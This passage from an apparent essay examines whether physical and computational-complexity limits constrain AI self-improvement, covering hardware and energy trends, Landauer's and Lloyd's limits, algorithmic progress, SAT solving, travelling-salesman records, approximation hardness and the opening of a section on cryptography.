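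Building more hardware can't continue at this pace for long. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips matched the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI's power use doubled every year from 10 gigawatts, it would equal today's entire supply in about eight and a half years.

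Money may run short before electricity does. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company's computing bill is growing fourfold a year. Growth in new computing power has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

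The first step of the argument looks fairly safe for the next few years. After that, growth probably slows toward the rate at which chips themselves improve, unless AI brings in enough revenue to pay for a much larger electricity supply. Growth of 40 percent a year would still be exponential, but doubling would take about two years instead of nine months.

### Landauer's limit and Lloyd's laptop

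Even the slower growth must eventually end. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing a bit reduces the memory's two possible states to one. That lowers the memory's entropy, so it must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

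Today's chips use far more energy per bit-operation than Landauer's minimum. An H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second by Epoch AI's measure, which counts one operation on 16-bit numbers as 16 bit-operations. Epoch AI lists the chip's power rating as 700 watts, so each bit-operation uses about 4.4 × 10^-14 joules, some 15 million times Landauer's minimum. The real gap is smaller, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many elementary logic steps and each may erase a bit. A 15-million-fold gap would leave room for 24 doublings of energy efficiency, which would take nearly sixty years if efficiency improved by a third each year, as at OpenAI's data centers.

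Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer can avoid it by keeping enough information to run every step backward. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way, though this takes extra steps or memory. Nobody has built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips.

Quantum mechanics sets a harder ceiling. A system with energy E needs a time of at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it. Each step of a computation requires such a change, so energy limits speed. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. Its energy, by E = mc², is about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows roughly 5 × 10^50 operations a second.

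Lloyd calculated a theoretical limit, and no one could use a laptop that reached it. The laptop would have to convert all its mass into energy for computing, at a temperature of over half a billion degrees. A one-liter object that hot radiates about as much power as the Sun.

Lloyd's ceiling is about 5 × 10^34 times the speed of a chip that performs 10^16 operations a second. Closing that gap would take 115 doublings, or nearly two centuries at 1.7 years each. An exhaustive search that takes 2^n steps gains one variable from each doubling, so reaching the ceiling would add about 115 variables. In one second, today's chip can try every assignment of 53 variables, and the ultimate laptop could try every assignment of 168. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's rate for a year, would reach about 275. That is still too few to solve the 300-variable formula from the account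 of SAT above by trying every assignment.

The same 115 doublings help far more when the number of steps grows as a fixed power of n. They allow a problem about 2 × 10^17 times larger if the steps grow as n², and about 4 × 10^11 times larger if they grow as n³, consistent with the earlier table of speed-ups. Physical limits therefore give little reason to expect that hardware will overcome exponential search, or that it will soon stop improving for other problems.

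### What speed has bought in practice

Most useful tasks have no neat formula for their running time, so researchers have to estimate how much speed helps from records of past performance. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the computing power that systems in five fields used with how well they performed, using records that in some cases go back to the 1950s.

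| Task | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecast | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Predicting protein structure | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

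In each field, performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, so exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear growth in performance.

Faster hardware improves chess play slowly because the number of positions to evaluate grows exponentially with each move of foresight. If each player had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. In weather forecasting, the work grows only as a power of the model's resolution, so doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computing. Yet forecasts also improved slowly. The average error at three days fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the US weather service increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Diminishing returns can evidently set in without exponential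 search, perhaps because each added detail matters less than the last.

The computer scientist Ed Felten described the same pattern in a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, and used it to question the idea of runaway self-improvement. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ratings have risen by an average of 37.6 points a year since 1957, while computing power grew by 38 percent a year.

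How disappointing that is depends on the scale used to measure improvement, as Walsh's objection to "exponential growth in intelligence" would suggest. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four, so a program given ten times the computing power would score about 80 percent against the original, however strong both already were. Measured by odds, chess programs have improved exponentially, at about 24 percent a year. Changing the scale doesn't help weather forecasters in the same way, because their users care about degrees.

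The percentages in the last column of the table may overstate the contribution of computing power. Computing power and programming skill grew over the same decades, so this kind of comparison tends to count gains from better programs as gains from computing power. For chess, only 12 percent of the improvement is attributed to anything else. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a test indicating that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer.

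The researchers respond that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of speed directly. The weather service, for instance, can take a forecast that normally runs for one hour on its computers and run it for two, to see what a machine twice as fast would gain. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the figure from the historical record. The chess and weather results are therefore fairly solid. The protein result is much weaker because it comes from only five systems. The oil result comes from only one company, because the other three that the study considered had too little data or data the researchers didn't trust.

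If returns like these are typical, steady progress requires computing power to keep growing exponentially at an affordable price. Thompson and colleagues point out that when chips stop getting cheaper, each equal gain in performance costs several times as much as the one before.

### Old programs on new machines

The 1994 chess test suggests a more direct way to compare hardware with algorithms, which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider applied systematically to SAT in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz processor and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

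| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver solved 106 formulas on the old machine, more than the 93 that the best old solver solved on the new machine. With two decades of hardware improvements, Grasp solved only three more formulas, as one would expect if the formulas it couldn't solve needed exponentially more time.

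New hardware and new software together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with the best old solver on the old machine, new hardware alone allowed 20 more formulas to be solved, new software alone 33 more, and both together 122 more. Any percentage of the progress credited to hardware is therefore somewhat arbitrary. The test also slightly favors the newer programs, since developers have often used this set of formulas to tune their solvers. Fichte and colleagues warn that other formulas might give a different result.

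In theory, better algorithms for 3-SAT have added even more. Today's chip can search exhaustively over 53 variables in one second. In the same time, the 1.307^n algorithm could handle about 137 variables, ignoring its overhead. Hardware speed would have to double 84 times for exhaustive search to reach 137 variables, which would take about 140 years at the recent rate.

SAT has attracted an unusual amount of effort, so it may not be typical. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to find out how algorithms in general have improved. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which gives exact solutions to one problem, and counted an advance only if it lowered the growth rate of the running time on the hardest inputs.

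About half of the algorithm families had barely improved, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Most of those large gains came from replacing an exponential method with a polynomial one, which no fixed hardware speedup can match on large enough inputs. For example, building the best possible search tree for a set of items took exponential time until 1971, when Donald Knuth found a method that takes n³ steps. Two other researchers cut that to about n log n the same year.

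For the families in between, whether algorithms improved faster than hardware depends on the size of the problem. With a thousand items, only 18 percent of the families had improved faster than hardware. With a billion items, 43 percent had, and the typical family had gained 28 percent a year. Hardware improved smoothly, whereas algorithms improved in rare, large jumps, which makes their progress hard to forecast. Sherry and Thompson found that the jumps had become less common since the 1970s. They couldn't tell whether researchers had run out of easy ideas, moved on to approximate methods, or already found the best possible algorithms.

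The survey leaves out approximate methods and all AI problems without an exact right answer, so it probably understates recent progress in software. It also can't show how much progress in algorithms depends on hardware. The economist Robin Hanson suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore on slow machines. Faster hardware would then let researchers try more of them. If he is right, a stall in hardware would also slow progress in algorithms.

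### The falling price of an AI answer

For AI systems, the best recent evidence is the price of a fixed level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

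A 13-fold fall in a year is 3.7 halvings. Chips, whose performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, account for about 0.6 of a halving. The remaining factor of nearly nine a year comes from everything else, such as smaller models that do the work of larger ones, more efficient software and thinner profit margins. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller gap between the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year, and raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

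The 13-fold figure is an average over very different rates. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think that companies may charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may reflect pricing rather than technology. A reader of their article raised the opposite worry, that investors are keeping prices below cost by covering the companies' losses. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

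Even the lowest of these estimates is well above the rate at which chips improve, so most of the recent fall in the cost of AI has come from software, not hardware. That strengthens Good's version of the singularity argument more than Kurzweil's. But the price of reaching a fixed score can fall a thousandfold while a harder task remains infeasible, so the fall is weak evidence of how much a higher score would cost.

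### The matrix multiplication exponent

There can also be a limit to how much faster an algorithm can get. OpenAI's November 2026 proof, mentioned above, established one of the most important of these limits, for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the way students learn takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the result, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians long assumed that no method could be faster. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that even two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, but eventually realized that seven are enough (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

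Saving one multiplication in eight compounds as matrices get larger. A computer can cut large matrices into quarters, treat the quarters as the entries of a two-by-two matrix, and multiply them using Strassen's trick. It can then cut up the quarters in the same way, and so on. Each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as about n^2.81.

The matrix multiplication exponent is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries and a computer has to produce each one. By August 2026, the best known method had brought the power down to 2.371339, according to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalog of open problems. Nobody had proved that it couldn't reach 2, and most researchers expected that it would.

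OpenAI's method of October 6 and its proof of November 24 together show that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. There are methods whose work grows as n^2.2501, or with an exponent as close to 2.25 as anyone likes, but none whose work grows as n^2.2499. In the long run, each doubling of n multiplies the work by at least about 4.76, rather than the factor of just over 4 that many had hoped for. Aaronson, who had been skeptical of that hope, was surprised that the true value is a simple fraction.

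On the same evening, OpenAI released a similar result for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method, from the 1960s, takes about N log N steps for a signal with N values. The new result reduces this to roughly N√(log N) and proves that no method built from simple linear operations can do fundamentally better. The possible speedup is therefore a factor of about √(log N), which is only about 4.5 for a million values, before any overhead.

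For matrices with 10,000 rows, the difference between n^2.25 and n² is a factor of ten. The theorem rules out gaining that factor through a better multiplication algorithm, even for an AI system that redesigns its own software. But it covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so the system can still look for savings elsewhere. Engineers already reduce the computation neural networks need without lowering the exponent, by using less precise numbers, skipping entries that hardly matter, and training smaller networks to do the same job.

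The exponent has mattered less in practice than its fame suggests, because it leaves out constant factors. A method that takes a million times n^2.25 steps needs fewer steps than one that takes n³ only when n is above 100 million. A single matrix of that size has 10^16 entries and would fill 20,000 terabytes at two bytes per entry. Sherry and Thompson found that in most families, improved algorithms have no larger constants than the ones they replace, but they named matrix multiplication as a conspicuous exception. As far as they knew, nobody had implemented the record-setting method of 1990 or its successors. Working software uses the schoolbook method, or occasionally Strassen's for large matrices, and AI chips contain circuits designed for the schoolbook method.

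## Why are NP-hard problems solved every day?

Companies plan delivery rounds and check circuit designs every day, although both problems are NP-hard. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. The hard inputs that theorists know how to build usually come from reductions. To prove that the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, for example, a theorist translates a logical formula into a map unlike any real country, with clusters of cities that represent variables and clauses, so that a short enough tour gives a satisfying assignment.

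Sorting shows how much the worst case can differ from the typical case. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item, separates the others into smaller and larger ones, and then sorts both groups in the same way. If the item it picks is always the smallest one left, sorting a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons. If the items arrive in random order, it takes about 25 million. Programmers have used quicksort for decades because the bad orderings are a tiny fraction of all possible orderings.

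### Ways round a worst-case theorem

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways around a hardness result in roughly increasing order of practical importance, from randomness near the start to changing the problem near the end.

If quicksort picks its dividing item at random, it is fast on average whatever order the items start in. Other randomized methods sometimes give a wrong answer, but repetition makes that unlikely. If each run independently has a one in four chance of missing the right answer, the chance that twenty runs all miss it is below one in a trillion. Still, few theorists expect randomness by itself to make a hard problem easy. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists among OpenAI's October results a proof that randomness adds no power to programs whose memory grows only as the logarithm of the input size.

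Randomness helps much more when an approximate answer is acceptable. Nobody knows an efficient way to count exactly the ways to give every worker a different job, which is the permanent problem from earlier. But in 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized method that estimates the number to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. One of the October results extends this to counting the ways to pair up the members of a single group.

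A theorem about one kind of method may not apply to a specialized method that works differently. Any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case to sort a million items. But a program that sorts a million people by age can count how many there are of each age and then write out the list, which takes about two million steps and no comparisons between people. Engineers specialize SAT solvers too. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, a system in which a language model writes search rules for one family of formulas at a time.

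Changing a problem is often better than solving it. A warehouse owner whose robots navigate badly can put barcodes on the floor, and a school with an impossible timetable can rent another room. Complexity theory doesn't cover such changes because it takes the problem as given.

Most of the success with the travelling salesman problem and SAT comes from the other two ways around NP-hardness, which are using the structure of real inputs and accepting answers slightly worse than the best.

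### The shortest walk to 81,998 bars

Modern methods can find the most efficient route between 22 cities "in a snap" on a phone, the mathematician William Cook points out in a lecture abstract from the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group. The Washington Post once reported that a laptop would need 1,000 years. Checking every tour would take about 800 years at a billion tours per second, but the 1962 method of Bellman, Held and Karp needs about two seconds at a billion steps per second. Everyday routes can be much larger than 22 cities, and an Amazon driver's round has 150 stops or more.

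In March 2025 Cook and three colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The tour takes 178 days to walk. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Even the 1962 method would need a number of steps more than 24,000 digits long.

The proof that no tour is shorter uses a relaxation, an easier version of the problem whose answer can't be longer than the best tour. Each link between two stops gets a number from 0 to 1, which Cook compares to sending half a salesman down each branch of a fork. The numbers on the links at each stop must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Linear programming then finds the numbers that give the smallest total length.

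The first answer usually isn't a valid tour. Three neighboring bars might form a closed triangle with no link to any other bar. The program then adds a rule that the links leaving that group must add up to at least two. Every real tour obeys this rule, so the relaxation still can't exceed the best tour, but excluding the triangle raises the lower bound. There are far too many such rules to write down in advance, so the program adds only the ones its current answer breaks. When new rules stop helping, it splits the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and continues with each part.

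Finding the tour took much less time than proving it optimal. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the data on December 10, 2024, and within an hour his heuristic program found a tour 0.09 percent longer than the shortest. He found the shortest tour the next day. The whole computation took three months and used about 44 years of processor time, shared among many processors.

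| Problem | Year solved | Subproblems in the search | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean problem has the most stops but needed by far the smallest search. The team spent longer on each subproblem, testing 16 ways of splitting it before choosing one. Cook wonders whether they were just lucky with this map, and nobody has the computing time to repeat such runs often enough to find out. Even so, processor time in the table does not rise with the number of stops, as it would if it depended mainly on them.

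These five problems use travel times or distances on real roads and paths. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the largest problem anyone has solved exactly came from chip design at Bell Laboratories. The program Concorde finished solving it in 2006. In 1954 the record was 49 cities.

Nobody knows the shortest tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, a much larger problem, but the best tour found so far is at most 0.0471 percent too long, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. Yuichi Nagata found that tour, which is about 7,515,756 kilometers long, in October 2025. Concorde established in 2007 that no tour can be shorter than about 7,512,218 kilometers. The gap was already 0.0474 percent in 2011, and fourteen more years of searching shortened the tour by only 22 kilometers. The tour may well be almost perfect and the lower bound weak, as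 was the case for a while in Korea. A gap of 0.05 percent wouldn't matter to a delivery company, because traffic delays have a far larger effect.

The same software can still be very slow on small problems. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed maps with only 200 cities that take Concorde several days to solve, more than a million times as long as an ordinary map of that size.

### How clause learning works

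Most leading SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and repeats this with another variable until it satisfies every clause or reaches a contradiction. The method is effective because of how it handles contradictions.

Suppose the solver guesses that x is true, makes a hundred guesses about other variables, and then guesses that y is true. The formula includes these three clauses:

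- y is false, or z is true
- x is false, or z is false, or w is true
- y is false, or w is false

The first clause forces z to be true. The second then forces w to be true, but the third forces w to be false. A plain backtracking search would undo its last guess and might run into the same contradiction again under many different combinations of the hundred guesses in between. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to its causes, x and y, and adds a new clause, "x is false, or y is false". It then returns to the point where it had guessed only x, and sets y to false. The new clause rules out every assignment in which x and y are both true, which is a quarter of all possible assignments.

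This works on very large formulas. Among 31,024 formulas from SAT competitions, the median formula has about 13,000 variables and 119,000 clauses, and the largest has 25.9 million variables and 872 million clauses (*GraphBench*, 2025). Solvers still fail on some formulas. In 2025, the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025).

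The 2026 results in SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) give an idea of how much extra hardware helps.

| Track in 2026 | Time limit per formula | Formulas the winner solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main (sequential) | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel (32 cores) | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud (800 cores) | 200 seconds | 301 |

The cloud winner had 25 times as many cores as the parallel winner and a fifth of the time, which gave it five times as much total computing, but it solved only one more formula. The comparison is imperfect because dividing a search among 800 cores wastes some of their work. But the result fits the earlier experiment with old and new solvers, in which two decades of better hardware barely helped the oldest solver.

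Researchers only partly understand why clause learning works so well on industrial formulas. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) examined 766 families of formulas that ask whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state within a given number of steps. As the number of steps rose, solving time grew linearly for some families, polynomially for others and exponentially for the rest. The study's explanation is that a solver can work through the easy formulas piece by piece, carrying only a little information from one piece to the next. Scrambling these formulas increased the amount of information to carry and slowed the solver down, which supports the explanation.

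Clause learning also has proven weaknesses. A person can easily see that 21 pigeons can't fit into 20 holes, one to a hole. But a clause-learning solver in effect produces a proof in resolution, a simple logical system, and Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Another technique, symmetry breaking, makes such formulas easy by using the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable. The winners of the main and parallel tracks in 2026 both used the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma. A formula that is hard for one method may be easy for another, and NP-hardness rules out only a single method that solves every formula efficiently.

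### Solvers that AI systems have improved

SAT solvers have become hard to improve by hand because they contain tens of thousands of lines of code and many interacting heuristics. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) automated this work with SATLUTION, a system that used one Claude model to plan changes to a solver and another to write the code. After each cycle, SATLUTION tested the new version on 400 formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition, using 800 processor nodes, and discarded it if it crashed or gave wrong answers.

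The system began with five solvers from 2024 and ran for 70 cycles. Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 formulas, which were new to the system. The best one solved 347, while that year's human-designed winner solved 334 on the same machines, so the number left unsolved fell by a fifth, from 66 to 53. This is a real improvement on a program that specialists had tuned for decades, but progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles, and versions of the system without human-written rules consistently did worse.

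By 2026 the SAT Competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can't win the regular prizes, according to its *Competition Tracks*.

AI systems have also improved the worst-case theory, though by less. The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Since 1974 the best general method had taken about 2^(0.5n) steps for n numbers, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes an algorithm that takes 2^(0.49n). Ignoring overhead, the new algorithm halves the work for 100 numbers, and it could handle a list about 2 percent longer in the same time.

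The same collection includes a polynomial-time method for a scheduling problem on three identical machines that theorists had been unable to classify since the 1970s. AI removed the possible barrier in this case, which shows that a scheduling problem can look intractable for fifty years without being NP-hard.

### Protein folding and exact chemistry

In 2014 the writer Ramez Naam argued against a sudden singularity, saying that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His examples, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, were computational chemistry and protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent half a century trying to predict the shape from the chain.

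There were good reasons to think that predicting how a protein folds was intractable. A chain of 100 links, each able to take just three positions, would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that folding is NP-hard even in a simplified model, where each amino acid either attracts or ignores its neighbors and the chain has to follow the lines of a cubic grid.

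Six years after Naam's essay, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a blind test with a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. DeepMind later released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold can predict protein shapes without refuting the NP-hardness theorem or finding a fast way to search all the shapes, partly because natural proteins are an unusual set of inputs. Most of them fold within seconds or minutes inside a cell, so finding their shape can't require an exponential search, and evolution has tended to eliminate chains that fold unreliably. AlphaFold also used information missing from the toy model, learning from some 170,000 known structures and comparing each protein with its relatives in other species. When two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change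 together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded shape.

AlphaFold 2 left much of protein folding unsolved. It predicted a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into that shape or how the protein moves afterwards. Many proteins also have flexible regions with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and unreliable at predicting how a single mutation changes a structure. Naam had written only that "some important scenarios" of protein folding are exponentially difficult, which may still be true. But he was wrong to treat this as evidence that the useful part of the problem was out of reach.

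Exact quantum chemistry is a better example for his argument. Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to treat them together, considering every way of distributing them among the available orbitals, the regions electrons can occupy in a molecule. With 18 electrons in 18 orbitals there are about 2.4 billion arrangements. With 24 of each there are 7 trillion, and with 50 of each about 1.6 × 10^28. Each additional electron and orbital multiplies the number by nearly four, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about five more of each. *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a proof that calculating the energy of interacting charged particles is hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers.

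Chemists mostly avoid the exact calculation. The work required by one widely trusted approximation grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. This takes a lot of computing but is feasible for small molecules, and less demanding methods cover larger ones. These approximations are least reliable when many electrons strongly affect one another, as in the metal clusters that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. Machine learning helps less here than it did with proteins, because chemists have no archive of exact answers for such systems, and a network trained on approximate calculations reproduces their errors.

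### The 0.878 limit for Max-Cut

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easier. If the distances in a travelling salesman problem can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within a factor of a million of the shortest, unless P = NP. The proof uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network of n points can visit each point exactly once using only existing links. Suppose the distance is 1 between linked points and more than a million times n between all others. If the round trip exists, its length is n, and any tour that travels between unlinked points is more than a million times longer. A method with that guarantee would therefore have to find such a round trip whenever there is one, which would solve the NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

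With real distances, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Under that restriction, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 guarantees a traveling salesman tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest one.

For other problems, theorists know exactly how good a guarantee can be. The goal in Max-Cut is to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible are cut, meaning that their ends are in different groups. Assigning each point by a coin toss cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method with an approximation ratio of about 0.878, which means that on every network it cuts, on average, at least 87.8 percent as many links as the best possible division.

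Their method first places the points on a sphere, generally one with many dimensions. Each link gets a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its ends, and the method arranges the points to maximize the total score. If every point had to sit at the north or south pole, each link would score 1 if the division cut it and 0 otherwise, so the total would equal the number of cut links. Allowing the whole sphere cannot lower the maximum, so the maximum is at least the number of links in the best cut. A computer can find this maximum in polynomial time to any accuracy needed.

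The second step slices the sphere in half at random through its center. The chance of separating two points θ degrees apart is θ/180. For opposite points, both the credit and the chance are 1. The ratio of chance to credit is lowest at about 134 degrees, where the chance is 0.742, the credit is 0.845, and the ratio is 0.878. The average cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the total credit.

The guarantee improves when the best cut is very large. If some division cuts 99 percent of the links, the method cuts about 93.6 percent on average, according to a formula in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

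For more than twenty years nobody could improve on 0.878 or prove that it was the limit. Johan Håstad had shown that guaranteeing more than 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard. Whether an algorithm could guarantee a ratio between the two depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game consists of a network of linked points, a set of colors and a rule for each link. Once the point at one end has a color, the rule allows only one color at the other end. If some coloring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because the color of one point determines the colors of its neighbors, then of their neighbors, and so on, which leaves only as many possibilities to try as there are colors. This method fails when a few rules have to be broken, because one broken rule can make every color derived from it wrong. As the blog post *unique games a three act play* (2010)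 explains, Khot conjectured that with enough colors it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some coloring obeys almost every rule from networks where every coloring breaks almost all of them. The thresholds could be 99 percent and 1 percent, or more extreme.

OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games in polynomial time. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, told her husband Aaronson that it relied on a bizarre new code and called it "some alien craziness".

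Khot and three colleagues had already shown that 0.878 is the limit for Max-Cut if the unique games conjecture is true. OpenAI also proved, without using unique games, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed ratio above Goemans and Williamson's unless P = NP.

The collection contains similar proofs for other problems. In the camera problem described earlier, vertex cover, a simple method guarantees at most twice the minimum number of cameras. It picks a street that no camera watches, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every street is covered. Any solution needs a camera on at least one end of each street the method picked, so the method never uses more than double the minimum. OpenAI proved that guaranteeing 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard. The limit is much harsher for the closest vector problem, which involves finding the point of a regular many-dimensional grid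 nearest to a given position. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, includes a proof that approximating the distance to that point is NP-hard even if the permitted error factor grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

### Walsh on heuristics

These theorems support the mathematical part of what Walsh wrote about heuristics. He named no example of a problem where even good approximate solutions are out of reach, but unique games are one if P ≠ NP. Superhuman intelligence would not remove this limit, because a machine that chooses cleverly among thousands of heuristics is still a single method, and the theorems apply to it if it finishes in polynomial time.

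Max-Cut is weaker support for his argument, because a guarantee of 87.8 percent of the optimum is already good enough for many purposes. All of these limits also concern the worst case, as NP-hardness itself does. A heuristic can come within a tenth of a percent of the optimum on every network an engineer ever gives it and still have no better guarantee than that. The travelling salesman problem has the same gap between guarantee and performance. Christofides's method guarantees a tour at most 50 percent too long. Helsgaun's program has no such guarantee, but it came within 0.09 percent in an hour.

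Typical inputs aren't always easy either. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes evidence that certifying an upper limit on the best cut is hard for random networks. The evidence depends on finding highly connected networks with unusually large cuts. Earlier computer searches had found examples with up to 10 points, and Google's AlphaEvolve system found some with as many as 163, which strengthened the bounds. But most users only need to find a good cut, not certify that no better one exists, much as a delivery company can use Helsgaun's tour without waiting months for the proof.

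To argue that these limits constrain a practical system, Walsh would have to show that its inputs resemble the ones that reductions produce. Cryptographers choose their inputs to be hard, so the limits are a justified concern in their field. Routing and scheduling are two of the most popular examples of intractability, but the record of the past seventy years on these problems mostly counts against his argument.

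## Does cryptography prove that some problems stay out of reach?

Cryptography is the best everyday evidence that some problems stay hard however fast computers become, but nobody has proved that any of the problems it uses are hard. Cryptographers, unlike delivery companies, can choose their problems, and they look for ones that nobody else can solve. When a browser connects securely to a bank, the two computers set up such a problem in a fraction of a second, and even an eavesdropper with a supercomputer should be unable to solve it.

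### One-way functions

Cryptographers need a stronger property than NP-hardness, which guarantees only that some inputs are hard. A code would be useless if an attacker could read half of the messages, even if the other half took longer than the age of the universe to decrypt.

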